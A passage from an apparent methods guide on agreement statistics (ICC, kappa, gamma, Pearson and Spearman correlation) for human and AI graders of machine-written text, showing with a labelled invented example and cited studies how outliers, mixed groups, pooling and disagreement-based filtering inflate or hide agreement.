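Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both versions of the ICC. If they are nearly equal, the raters are about equally strict. If the consistency version is clearly higher, as it is for R1 and R3, the raters differ in strictness, and a study should report both versions. A difference like R3's is easy to correct by adding five points to every total, but the scattered differences between R1 and R2 can't be corrected this way.

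Like any measure of reliability, the ICC is higher when the documents vary more, and most of the variance behind R1 and R2's 0.95 comes from D6. The usual significance tests for the ICC also assume normally distributed scores, and scores for a set of good reports with one failure are far from normal. Fang, Hutson and Yu (2025), in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, simulated raters whose true ICC was zero. With one distribution that often produced extreme values, the standard test wrongly indicated agreement in 20% of samples of 200, instead of the intended 5%.

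Readers should also check whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* reports both for three evaluators who scored 132 answers to dental questions. The ICC for the average is usually higher because averaging cancels some of the raters' errors. The ICC of R1 and R2's averaged totals is 0.97, but this figure is relevant only if two raters will also score every future document.

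### The case for reporting correlation with agreement

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue in *Agreement is overrated* that studies of machine-written text should report correlation together with agreement, rather than drop it as Bland and Altman's criticism might suggest. They reviewed 135 papers from conferences on text generation between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported agreement between raters, and the figures were mostly low. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.53 and Cohen's kappa 0.40, both below the common cut-off of 0.67.

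Amidei and colleagues argue that qualities like fluency and usefulness have no correct score, and that two careful people can reasonably hold different standards. Expecting identical scores may therefore be unrealistic. A better test is whether one judge's scores predict another's, which correlation measures. They don't think most of these evaluations were worthless. In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), they warned that pushing annotators to agree could reward text that is less like natural human language.

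They support the argument with three case studies, using Fleiss' kappa for agreement and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma for correlation. Gamma is similar to Kendall correlation but leaves out tied pairs:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

In a pilot study, seven judges scored ten questions about passages of text. On fluency, a yes/no criterion, the three native English speakers had a kappa below 0.4 but a gamma of 1. The other four judges had a gamma of 0.27. One native speaker never gave a question a higher score than the other two, and so seems to have been consistently stricter.

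The second case study used 5,822 image descriptions, which three experts had scored from 1 to 4 for correctness. Kappa was 0.52 and gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second usually gave a higher score than the first, and the third a higher score than the second.

In the third, six judges working in pairs had scored computer-generated questions on five criteria. Each pair had scored between 7 and 158 questions in common. Kappa was again low and gamma mostly high. The correlations also showed that two judges' scores for the variety of the questions matched other judges' scores poorly, so Amidei and colleagues advised caution with those scores.

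These results are a good reason to look beyond kappa, but gamma exaggerates the contrast. Suppose rater A passes nine of ten documents and rater B passes five of those nine. They disagree on four documents, and kappa is 0.20. Gamma is still 1, because B never passes a document that A fails. Spearman correlation, which accounts for ties, is 0.33. A perfect gamma on a yes/no criterion with ten questions is therefore weak evidence that the raters share a sense of quality.

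Gamma can also be as low as −1. In the skewed set from the discussion of kappa, it is −1 even though the raters agreed on 80 of 100 items, because they never failed the same item. One pair of judges in the third case study also had a gamma of −1, on a criterion with two possible scores. Amidei and colleagues note that ignoring minus signs would raise the pair's average to 0.72. But that would count judges who order the questions in opposite ways as consistent.

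Fleiss' kappa also widens the gap because it ignores the distance between scores. On the image descriptions' four-point scale, small differences in strictness between raters lower it sharply. A weighted kappa or an ICC would have made the comparison fairer.

Klaus Krippendorff, who developed Krippendorff's alpha, raised the main objection to correlation decades earlier, in a passage that Amidei and colleagues quote. Correlation measures how well one rater's scores fit a line Y = a + bX, for any a and b, whereas agreement requires Y = X. A high correlation can therefore hide a difference in strictness as large as R3's. Amidei and colleagues would reply that such differences are sometimes legitimate, and that they recommend using correlation in addition to agreement, not instead of it.

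Their argument applies to some rubric items more than others. Two people can reasonably set different standards for "the report is engaging". If they disagree on "the report states its sample size", usually someone missed something or the item is unclear. A high correlation doesn't show which kind of disagreement occurred, so it can't justify leaving a vague item as it is.

### Correlation and agreement in published studies

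*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies that compared AI graders with people. It recorded quadratic weighted kappa from 38 studies and a Pearson or Spearman correlation from 22. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80, and were slightly higher overall than the kappa values.

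The comparison is loose because the two sets of figures come from different studies. If a study reported both kappa and a correlation, Li, Chen and colleagues kept only the kappa. They did not calculate averages, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported a range. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the figures mostly describe older models.

There is nevertheless a mathematical reason to expect the pattern. For two raters with means m₁ and m₂, variances s₁² and s₂², and covariance s₁₂ (all calculated by dividing by the number of documents),

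quadratic weighted kappa = 2s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Pearson correlation is s₁₂/(s₁s₂). It equals quadratic kappa if the raters have the same average and the same spread. If the correlation is positive, any difference in average or spread makes kappa lower than the correlation. For R1 and R3, Pearson correlation is 1 and quadratic kappa is 0.14. Reporting only a correlation can therefore make agreement look better than kappa would.

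A field experiment at the clothing company Gap shows why several measures are useful. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, had 388 employees write business documents with an AI assistant, some in pairs and some alone. GPT-4o-mini scored the documents out of 22 or 20 points, and the larger GPT-4o scored a random sample of 176 again. The results resemble those for R1 and R2 on every measure except one:

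| Measure | R1 and R2 | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.43 | 0.875 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.922 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.95 | 0.921 |
| Mean difference | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.50 | 1.81 |

The AI graders' totals were slightly further apart than R1's and R2's, but the AI graders ordered the documents much more consistently. This is probably because the experiment's documents varied more evenly in quality, whereas five of the six in the invented set have similar totals. If the true scores had varied half as widely, with errors of the same size, the ICC would have been about 0.74.

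These figures all compare one AI grader with another. Farach and colleagues also had eight trained people, working in pairs, score some of the documents without seeing the AI scores, and 61 documents received two human ratings. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 15.6 points and the human scores averaged 10.7. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o-mini's scores and the average human scores was 0.79 for documents that employees wrote in pairs and 0.58 for those they wrote alone. The two AI graders therefore agreed closely with each other, but on scores almost five points higher than people gave.

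Farach and colleagues also report weighted kappas of −0.40 and −0.21 between the AI grader and the individual human raters. These are hard to reconcile with the positive correlations because, by the formula above, a difference in strictness can push quadratic kappa towards zero but not below it.

Whether the AI grader's higher scores matter depends on how they are used. The experiment's main result was that pairs who had to follow a set procedure for working with the AI scored 4.96 points lower than pairs who worked as they liked. The AI grader's average excess of 4.9 points is almost as large as this effect, but it cancels out of the comparison if it is the same for both groups. Farach and colleagues found no significant difference in the excess between the groups, although 61 documents are too few to rule out a moderate one. If the company had instead required every plan to score at least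 15, the AI grader would have approved many plans that the human graders would have rejected.

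## How outlier documents create or hide agreement

Much of the apparent agreement between R1 and R2 comes from one document. They gave D6 totals of 3 and 2, while every other total is between 14 and 18. A model that hit its length limit after one page could produce a report like this. Here are the statistics with and without D6:

| Measure | All six documents | Without D6 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 72.5% | 68% |
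| Chance agreement | 57% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.43 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.95 | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Limits of agreement | −3.8 to 4.2 | −4.4 to 4.4 |

Real data would rarely give exact zeros, but a failed document can affect any small set in the same way.

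### Why the figures change

The two raters gave D6 the same verdict on 19 items, and 17 of those shared verdicts were fails. Including D6 raises percent agreement only from 68% to 72.5%, because the other five documents supply 100 of the 120 pairs of verdicts.

Kappa changes more because D6 also affects chance agreement. The 17 shared failures lower the raters' rates of "met" verdicts from 80% to 69% and 68%. These rates are closer to an even split, so chance agreement falls from 68% to 57%. With all six documents, observed agreement is 15.5 percentage points above chance. About 4.5 of those points come from the extra matches and 11 from the drop in chance agreement.

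A similar shift appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which pairs of annotators judged whether the points made in reviews of scientific papers were correct. For reviews written by people, the annotators agreed on 84.7% of points and kappa was 0.12. For AI reviews, they agreed on 87.6% and kappa was 0.47. Chance agreement was therefore about 83% for the human reviews and 77% for the AI reviews. If it had been 77% for both, kappa for the human reviews would have been about 0.35, so most of the gap in kappa comes from the mix of verdicts. AC1 was nearly the same for both, at 0.81 and 0.84.

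The correlations change because D6 supplies nearly all the variation between documents. The numerator of the Pearson formula for R1 and R2 was 151.7, but the corresponding sum for D1 to D5 alone is zero. D6 is 13 points below the average of the other five for R1 and 14 points below for R2, and these gaps contribute 5/6 × 13 × 14 = 151.7. The correlation of 0.94 therefore does not reflect how the raters scored the five competent reports relative to each other.

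The ICC compares the variation between documents (MS_D) with the error (MS_E). Removing D6 reduces MS_D from 62.75 to 2.5 and raises MS_E from 2.08 to 2.5. The two are then equal, so the ICC is zero.

Including D6 hardly changes the Bland–Altman limits, because they depend only on the differences between the two raters' totals for each document. For D6, the totals differ by one point.

Both columns of the table are correct. The figures for six documents reflect that both raters recognised a failed report. The figures for five documents give no evidence that the raters would agree on which competent report is better, so a researcher planning to choose between competent reports should not rely on the 0.94.

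### How far ranks protect against an outlier

D6 inflates Spearman correlation less than Pearson correlation, because only its rank counts. To see the difference, suppose both raters give the sixth document the same total, and that total varies:

| Total for the sixth document | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

Pearson correlation keeps rising as the sixth document gets worse. Spearman correlation stays at 0.43, because the document can't be lower than last.

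Ranking D6 last still counts toward the raters' agreement. D6 belongs to 5 of the 15 pairs of documents, and the raters put all five in the same order. They agree on only 5 of the other 10 pairs, which is what we would expect by chance.

Ranks protect better in larger sets. If two raters' rankings of n documents have a Spearman correlation of zero, adding one document that both rank last raises it to

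3 / (n + 2)

If two raters both rank an outlier last but their rankings of the other documents are uncorrelated, the Spearman correlation is 0.43 with five other documents, 0.14 with 20 and 0.06 with 50. Pearson correlation falls much more slowly. It would be 0.80 with 20 other documents and 0.62 with 50 if those documents were as spread out as D1 to D5 and the outlier were 13 points below their average. Using ranks therefore protects well against one failure among 50 reports but poorly in a set of six.

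### How one document can hide agreement

An outlier can also make raters look inconsistent when they mostly agree. Suppose R1 and R2 rank five reports in the same order, with totals from 14 to 18. A sixth report is fluent but cites sources that don't exist. R1 looks up the sources and gives the report 3, the lowest total, while R2 doesn't check them and gives it 19, the highest.

The sixth report has a rank difference of five. It also pushes each of the others up one place in R1's ranking but not in R2's, so each of them has a rank difference of one. The squared differences add up to 25 + 5 = 30, and Spearman correlation falls from 1 to

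1 − (6 × 30)/(6 × 35) = 0.14

Pearson correlation falls further, from 1 to −0.44. The item-level statistics fall less. If the raters give identical verdicts on the first five reports, and R2 passes every item that R1 passes on the sixth, the raters agree on 104 of 120 verdicts (87%), and kappa is 0.64.

Raters who disagree mildly about every report could also produce a Spearman correlation of 0.14. Those raters might need a clearer rubric, whereas R1 and R2 need a rule about checking sources. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the correlation alone.

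### Evidence from machine translation and grammar correction

The clearest demonstration with real data comes from machine translation, where researchers test automatic metrics (programs that score translations) by comparing their scores with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined results from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation. People had rated translations from 0 to 100, and the organisers averaged the ratings for each translation system, then calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and each metric's scores. The systems correspond to the documents in the running example, and the human ratings and the metric correspond to the two raters.

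These are some of the results before and after removing outlier systems:

| Languages | Metric | Systems removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 2 of 22 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 2 of 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | ESIM | 2 of 22 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 2 of 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian–English | BLEU | 1 of 11 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
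| Gujarati–English | YiSi-2 | 1 of 11 | −0.57 | 0.82 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | 1 of 12 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

YiSi-2 scores a translation by comparing it with the original text instead of a human translation. For English–German, its correlation of 0.92 with human ratings came almost entirely from its low score for one system that was far worse than the rest. Among the other 20 systems, its scores were unrelated to the human ratings. R1's and R2's totals are likewise unrelated to each other for D1 to D5.

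The same two outliers made BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, look almost as good as ESIM, a trained neural network. Without the outliers, ESIM was clearly better.

In the last two rows, the outlier lowered the correlation. For Gujarati–English, it hid strong agreement about the other ten systems. For English–Russian, YiSi-2's scores for the other 11 systems had almost no relation to the human ratings, and the correlation became strongly negative because YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system. Removing an outlier like this raises the correlation but also removes a real error from the record, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the figure without outliers.

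They also found that correlations are unstable in small sets of similar systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two sets differ by only one system. The zero for D1 to D5 shows that the 0.94 was unfounded, but five similar reports are too few to establish that R1 and R2 have no common ranking.

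In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) found outliers that acted in both directions on the same metric. They collected human rankings of corrected student essays and compared them with the scores of M², a metric that checks a program's edits against edits made by experts. Their main comparison covered 12 sets of corrections. They then added the uncorrected text and two fluent rewrites, one by human experts and one by GPT-3.5:

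| Texts compared | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 12 sets of corrections | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| With the uncorrected text | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| With the two fluent rewrites | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| With all three | 0.57 | 0.32 |

People ranked the uncorrected text last, and M² gives the lowest possible score to a text with no edits. Adding this text to the other 12 raised the Spearman correlation from 0.76 to 0.81, which is exactly the increase the formula produces when two raters both put an added text last. The increase is therefore not evidence that M² had become better at ordering the other 12.

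The rewrites lowered the correlation. People ranked them first and second, but M² scored them too low, probably because a reworded sentence shares few edits with the experts' list. Comparing ranks instead of scores again reduced the effect but did not remove it. With all three texts included, the Pearson correlation of 0.57 combines one effect that raises it with another that lowers it, so it only appears to show moderate agreement.

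M²'s correlation falls when the rewrites are added because of a weakness in M², not a fault in the data. For SOME, a metric trained on human ratings, the Pearson correlation with human ratings rose from 0.89 on the 12 sets to 0.93 with the rewrites added. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend using the 12 sets as a baseline and adding the rewrites to test how well a metric handles fluent corrections.

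Outliers usually matter less in large sets of individual texts. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human scores for 2,571 summaries and 2,604 translations in six Indian languages. Removing outliers changed none of the correlations by more than 0.05. The paper describes the effect of outliers as significant and reports that one metric's correlation for faithfulness rose by 79% without them, but that rise was from 0.048 to 0.086. The 1-to-5 scale also left little room for extreme scores.

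### Mixing weak and strong documents

Mixing reports from a weak model and a strong one can have the same effect as an isolated outlier, even if each group contains many reports.

Suppose researchers add five reports by a weaker model to D1 to D5, and both raters' totals follow the same pattern as before, ten points lower. R1's totals for the new reports are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and R2's are 5, 8, 6, 4 and 7. Every correlation is zero within each group, but across all ten reports the Pearson correlation is 0.93 and the Spearman correlation is 0.76. The raters agree on the order of 35 of the 45 pairs, made up of all 25 pairs with one report from each model and only 10 of the 20 pairs from the same model.

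Using ranks protects less against two separate groups of reports than against one failed document, and adding more reports doesn't help. If the groups are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, Spearman correlation stays at 0.75 or above however many reports each group contains, even if the raters' rankings within the groups are unrelated.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied this problem in tests of summarisation systems in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. In one data set, the systems' scores on the metric ROUGE formed low, medium and high groups, plus one outlier. Deutsch and colleagues recalculated Kendall correlations between metrics and human ratings using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. For BERTScore, another metric, the correlation was 0.77 for all pairs but 0.42 for the closest 20%.

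Researchers typically report improvements of about half a ROUGE point over earlier systems. Among pairs of systems whose scores differed by no more than that, ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was 0.08 in one data set and 0.0 in the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 for all pairs. Most of ROUGE's apparent agreement with people therefore came from pairs with larger score differences, which researchers seldom need to compare.

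Part of the fall may come from the human ratings, which are less reliable for systems of similar quality. The closest 20% of pairs in the first data set also includes only 24 pairs. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for more human judgments of similar systems.

Mixed groups of reports can also raise an AI grader's measured agreement with experts. In *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts scored reports by four deep research agents on 50 tasks. An AI grader with a simple prompt gave the agents average scores that had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the experts' averages. But when the grader compared two reports on the same task, it preferred the same one as the experts only 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A more elaborate grading method raised this to 71%, but the correlation could hardly improve.

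The four agents form two groups. On the full benchmark, the elaborate method gave Google's and OpenAI's agents 48.9 and 47.0, and Perplexity's and xAI's 42.3 and 40.2. If another grader swapped the two scores within each group, its scores would still have a correlation of 0.84 with the originals. With only four agents, a grader can achieve a high correlation by recognising which two are better.

An AI grader may also exaggerate the gap between groups. In *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, an AI grader's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other. The paper attributes this to the grader's tendency to overrate the best models and underrate the worst. This tendency raises the Pearson correlation if it increases the gap between models more than the grader's other variation, even though the grader's scores end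 up further from the human ones. Stretching every score by the same factor would leave the correlation unchanged.

Two good remedies are to calculate agreement separately within each group and to compare similar documents from the start. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) took the second approach, choosing pairs of reports by their overall scores to avoid trivial comparisons. Its AI grader agreed with the experts' majority preference on 73.5% of pairs, which is more informative than the correlation of 0.96 between average scores for whole systems.

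Machine translation researchers have moved towards pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that a metric puts in the same order as people do. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, favour it partly because outliers can push Pearson correlation arbitrarily close to 1. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) also objects to using Pearson correlation with as few as 12 systems. But easy pairs still raise pairwise accuracy. For R1 and R2, it is 67% with D6 and 50% without it.

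The 2024 Conference on Machine Translation adopted a refinement of pairwise accuracy called soft pairwise accuracy, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026). Soft pairwise accuracy replaces the right-or-wrong result for each pair with a graded one based on statistical significance. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced the measure and found that it changed less than ordinary pairwise accuracy when systems or ratings were removed.

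### Finding outliers

A plot of one rater's totals against the other's is the best place to start. For R1 and R2, D6 is alone in the bottom left corner, and the other five documents form a small cluster with no trend. Two separate clusters would indicate a mixture of weak and strong documents. A point far from the diagonal is a document that the raters scored very differently, which a high correlation can hide. In *FindLink* (2026), for example, human and AI scores for 12 systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, but one system received 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the AI grader.

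A numerical rule helps when there are too many documents to inspect by eye. Mathur and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.483 × median of |total − median total|

robust score = (total − median total) / MAD

R1's totals have a median of 15.5. Their distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 12.5, with a median of 1.5. Multiplying this by 1.483, which makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the totals are normally distributed, gives a MAD of 2.22. D6's robust score is therefore (3 − 15.5)/2.22 = −5.6 on R1's totals, and it is −6.1 on R2's. Mathur and colleagues treat scores beyond 2.5 in either direction as outliers, while Kulkarni and colleagues use 3.5, so D6 is an outlier by either rule.

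The more familiar method, which counts standard deviations from the mean, would probably miss D6, because an extreme document pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. R1's totals have a mean of 13.8 and a standard deviation of 5.5, so D6 is only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) flags ratings that are more than three standard deviations away. This rule can't flag anything in a set of six, because no value among n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. That limit is 2.04 for six documents and doesn't reach three until there are 11.

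When most totals are nearly identical, the MAD becomes very small and ordinary documents get extreme scores. If more than half of the totals are equal, the MAD is zero and the robust score is undefined. Kulkarni and colleagues' rule flagged 61 of at most 450 Bengali summaries for their coverage of the source. That is about one in seven, so the rule was probably not finding isolated failures. A flag is therefore a reason to read a document but does not by itself justify deleting it.

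Recalculating the statistics with one document left out at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Document left out | Percent agreement | Kappa | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| D1 | 76% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| D2 | 72% | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| D3 | 73% | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| D4 | 74% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| D5 | 72% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
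| D6 | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kappa and Pearson correlation are fairly stable when any one document other than D6 is left out, but both fall to zero without D6. Spearman correlation ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 even with D6 included, because one document can change the ranking considerably in such a small set.

This check can miss outliers that come in groups. If the set contained a second failed report with the same totals as D6, the Pearson correlation would still be at least 0.94 after leaving out either one, because the other would remain. A plot would show both, and the researchers could then leave them out together.

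### Deciding whether an outlier belongs

Whether to keep an outlier depends on which documents the agreement figure is meant to describe. If a research group will send every output to its raters, including truncated ones, D6 belongs in the set. Even then, a set with one failed report in six would overrepresent failures if only one in a hundred normally fails. If software will reject incomplete reports before anyone scores them, the figure without D6 is more relevant.

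Researchers should base the decision to exclude a document on something other than its scores, ideally a rule they set in advance. For example, they could exclude any report that stops before its conclusion. They should still count the excluded reports when they evaluate the model, because often failing to finish is a flaw.

The same question arises when researchers deliberately choose varied documents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) selected 300 samples of model behaviour from the bottom, middle and top thirds of AI graders' scores. The paper warns that this widened the range of scores, so the agreement figures apply only to that subset. Selecting samples this way is a sensible test of whether raters can recognise very good and very bad work, but it doesn't show how well they would agree on a typical batch.

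If the right choice is unclear, it is best to report both figures and explain what the outlier was. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) did this for an unusual annotator instead of an unusual document. Excluding that person did not change the main interpretation of the evaluators' behaviour, but one pattern, in which an answer rested on a valid alternative reading of the question, became noticeably less common. Readers could therefore see which finding depended on one person. For R1 and R2, a suitable sentence would be: "Pearson correlation was 0.94 for all six reports and 0 without D6, which stopped after one page."

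### Why disagreement is not a reason to drop a document

Removing documents *because* the raters disagreed about them guarantees that agreement will look better. R1's and R2's totals differ most on D2 and D4, by three points each. Among D1 to D5, dropping these two would raise Spearman correlation from 0 to 1, but the raters would still conflict on 20 of the remaining 60 verdicts, and kappa would be −0.04.

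Mathur and colleagues avoid this mistake by looking for outliers in the human ratings alone. Methods that search both sets of scores together can flag a system because the metric and the people disagree about it, and removing that system would hide the metric's error. When neither rater is the standard, a similar precaution is to treat a document as an outlier only if both raters' totals are extreme in the same direction. D6 meets this test, but the report with invented sources would stay in the set because R1 gave it 3 and R2 gave it 19.

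Some published studies remove texts on which raters disagreed. Kulkarni and colleagues began with 5,400 texts, filtered out those on which their annotators disagreed strongly, and reported correlations between the annotators for the remaining 5,175. They removed only about 4% of the texts, but these would have lowered the correlations most. The published correlations therefore overstate how well the annotators agreed on the original set.

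Du and colleagues used a stricter filter. They dropped the tasks on which the experts' ICC was negative, which left 37 of 50. Within those tasks, the Pearson correlation between their AI grader's scores and the experts' scores averaged 0.60. They label this figure as filtered and explain, reasonably, that inconsistent expert scores would distort the comparison. But the ICC can also be negative because the four reports are similar in quality. The filter may therefore have removed many of the hardest comparisons, and the 0.60 describes only tasks on which the experts agreed to some extent.

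*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows that items on which graders agree can be much easier than the rest. A panel of nine AI graders was correct on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, but on only 63.1% of the 681 where at least one disagreed. Keeping only the unanimous items would have raised the panel's measured accuracy from about 72% on all 1,000 items to 91%.

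Such filters can also discard most of the data. In one data set that Huynh and colleagues used, requiring all three human raters to give the same overall score would have kept only 25.9% of the responses.

Researchers can legitimately remove a document on which the raters disagree if the reason is an error, such as one rater opening the wrong file or receiving a corrupted copy. They should also check for the same error in documents on which the raters agreed.

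## Finding which items, documents and raters cause the disagreement

R1 and R2 conflict on 33 of their 120 pairs of verdicts. If most of those conflicts came from two vague items, rewriting those items would fix the problem. If one rater were stricter than the other, or the documents were hard to judge, rewriting items would do little to reduce the disagreement. Counting the conflicts separately by rater, document and item can often distinguish these cases, which a single agreement figure can't do.

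### Counting the conflicts

The conflicts split 17 to 16, so neither rater is noticeably stricter. D1 to D5 have 9, 5, 6, 7 and 5 conflicts respectively, and D6 has one. D1 has the most, but this is only weak evidence that it is the hardest document to judge. If the 32 conflicts on the first five documents had fallen at random, each document would have had 6.4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, so a document with nine would be unremarkable.

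Counts by item need more caution because six documents give only six pairs of verdicts per item. If each document kept its number of conflicts but they fell on random items, an average of four of the 20 items would have at least three conflicts, and therefore 50% agreement or less, even though no item was worse than any other. Deleting those four would raise percent agreement from 72.5% to about 79% without making the remaining items any clearer.

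An item with conflicts on at least five of the six documents would be stronger evidence of a fault, since chance would produce such an item in fewer than one in ten sets. Researchers usually need dozens of documents to judge individual items. They should also check any flagged item on different documents.

### Why pooling items misleads

Pooling the verdicts from all items avoids these small counts, but it can make raters look consistent when they aren't. Suppose two raters each score two items on 100 documents:

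| | Easy item | Hard item | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Only rater A "met" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Only rater B "met" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Neither | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Percent agreement | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

On the easy item, each rater fails ten documents, and they fail only one in common, which is the number expected by chance. On the hard item, each rater passes ten documents, and they pass only one in common, again as expected by chance. Neither result is evidence that the raters can recognise the same good or bad documents. The pooled kappa is 0.64 only because both raters pass the easy item more often than the hard one.

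Kappa rises because pooling changes the estimate of chance:

pooled chance disagreement = average chance disagreement within items + 2 × covariance of the raters' pass rates

Both raters have a pass rate of 0.9 on one item and 0.1 on the other, so the covariance between their pass rates is 0.16. Pooling the items adds twice this covariance to the average within-item chance disagreement, giving 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50, which raises kappa. If the raters had high pass rates on different items, the covariance would be negative and pooling would lower kappa.

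D6 raised kappa in a similar way, but a rubric is meant to distinguish documents. Raters' agreement that D6 was worse than the other documents is therefore more useful than their agreement that one item is easier than another, which doesn't help to choose between two reports.

A simple remedy is to calculate the expected conflicts within each item and add them up. The raters have 36 conflicts in total, and 18 are expected by chance on each item, so kappa is 1 − 36/(18 + 18) = 0. This method also works when an item's own kappa is undefined because both raters passed it on every document, since such an item adds nothing to the observed or expected conflicts.

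Pooling different pairs of raters can cause the same problem. In *Estimating Inter-Rater Reliability Using Pooled Data Induces Paradoxical Confounding*, Yarnold (2015) compared pooled and separate results for ratings of how urgently emergency patients needed care. The pooled results showed Simpson's paradox, in which combined data follow a different pattern from the groups within them. Yarnold warns that published reliability figures from pooled data are probably too high.

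Researchers can also calculate agreement separately for groups of documents, as Lv and colleagues did for research reports on different subjects. Some of the variation between groups is due to chance. Statisticians have developed tests of whether kappa is the same in every group, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* provides one for AC1. These tests require independent groups, so they are better suited to comparing reports on different subjects than to comparing items scored in the same reports.

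### Items that raters read differently

Agreement can vary widely between the items of one rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents seven yes/no criteria for judging whether a chatbot responds safely to someone with psychosis. Two people scored 64 responses, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final verdicts. Three AI graders scored the same responses. The AI graders' kappas with the final verdicts ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the grader and criterion.

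Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed perfectly with the people on whether a response failed to suggest professional help. But when Reese and colleagues took the majority verdict of the three graders, kappa was only 0.34 for whether a response encouraged or embellished a delusion. They suggest that the professional-help criterion was the least ambiguous, while "embellishing" is abstract and hard to tie to particular features of a response.

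These figures show which criteria were difficult for AI graders, but people may find different ones difficult. The two people had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but this pools all seven criteria and may partly reflect agreement about which problems are common. Reese and colleagues had also reworded the criteria that had poor agreement in a trial on three other prompts, so agreement might have varied more between criteria with the original wording.

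Which item looks worst can also depend on the statistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of scientists answered up to three questions about each point in an AI-written review:

| Question | Points | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the point correct? | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is it? | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

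Significance has the lowest agreement on every measure, although it had three possible answers instead of two, which makes exact matches harder. Evidence has the highest percent agreement and AC1, but a lower kappa than correctness. The implied chance agreement for evidence is 92%, so nearly all the points must have received the same answer. The questions also cover different sets of points, because the scientists judged evidence only for points they considered correct and at least marginally significant.

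Specific items generally produce better agreement than broad ones. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) found that agreement on physics exams was higher for skills such as converting between vector forms than for criteria that required interpretation or a long procedure. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), rubrics for particular medical cases ranked doctors and AI systems more consistently than several broader ratings did. That test repeated each consultation with a different actor as the patient, so some of the inconsistency may come from the conversations rather than the scoring.

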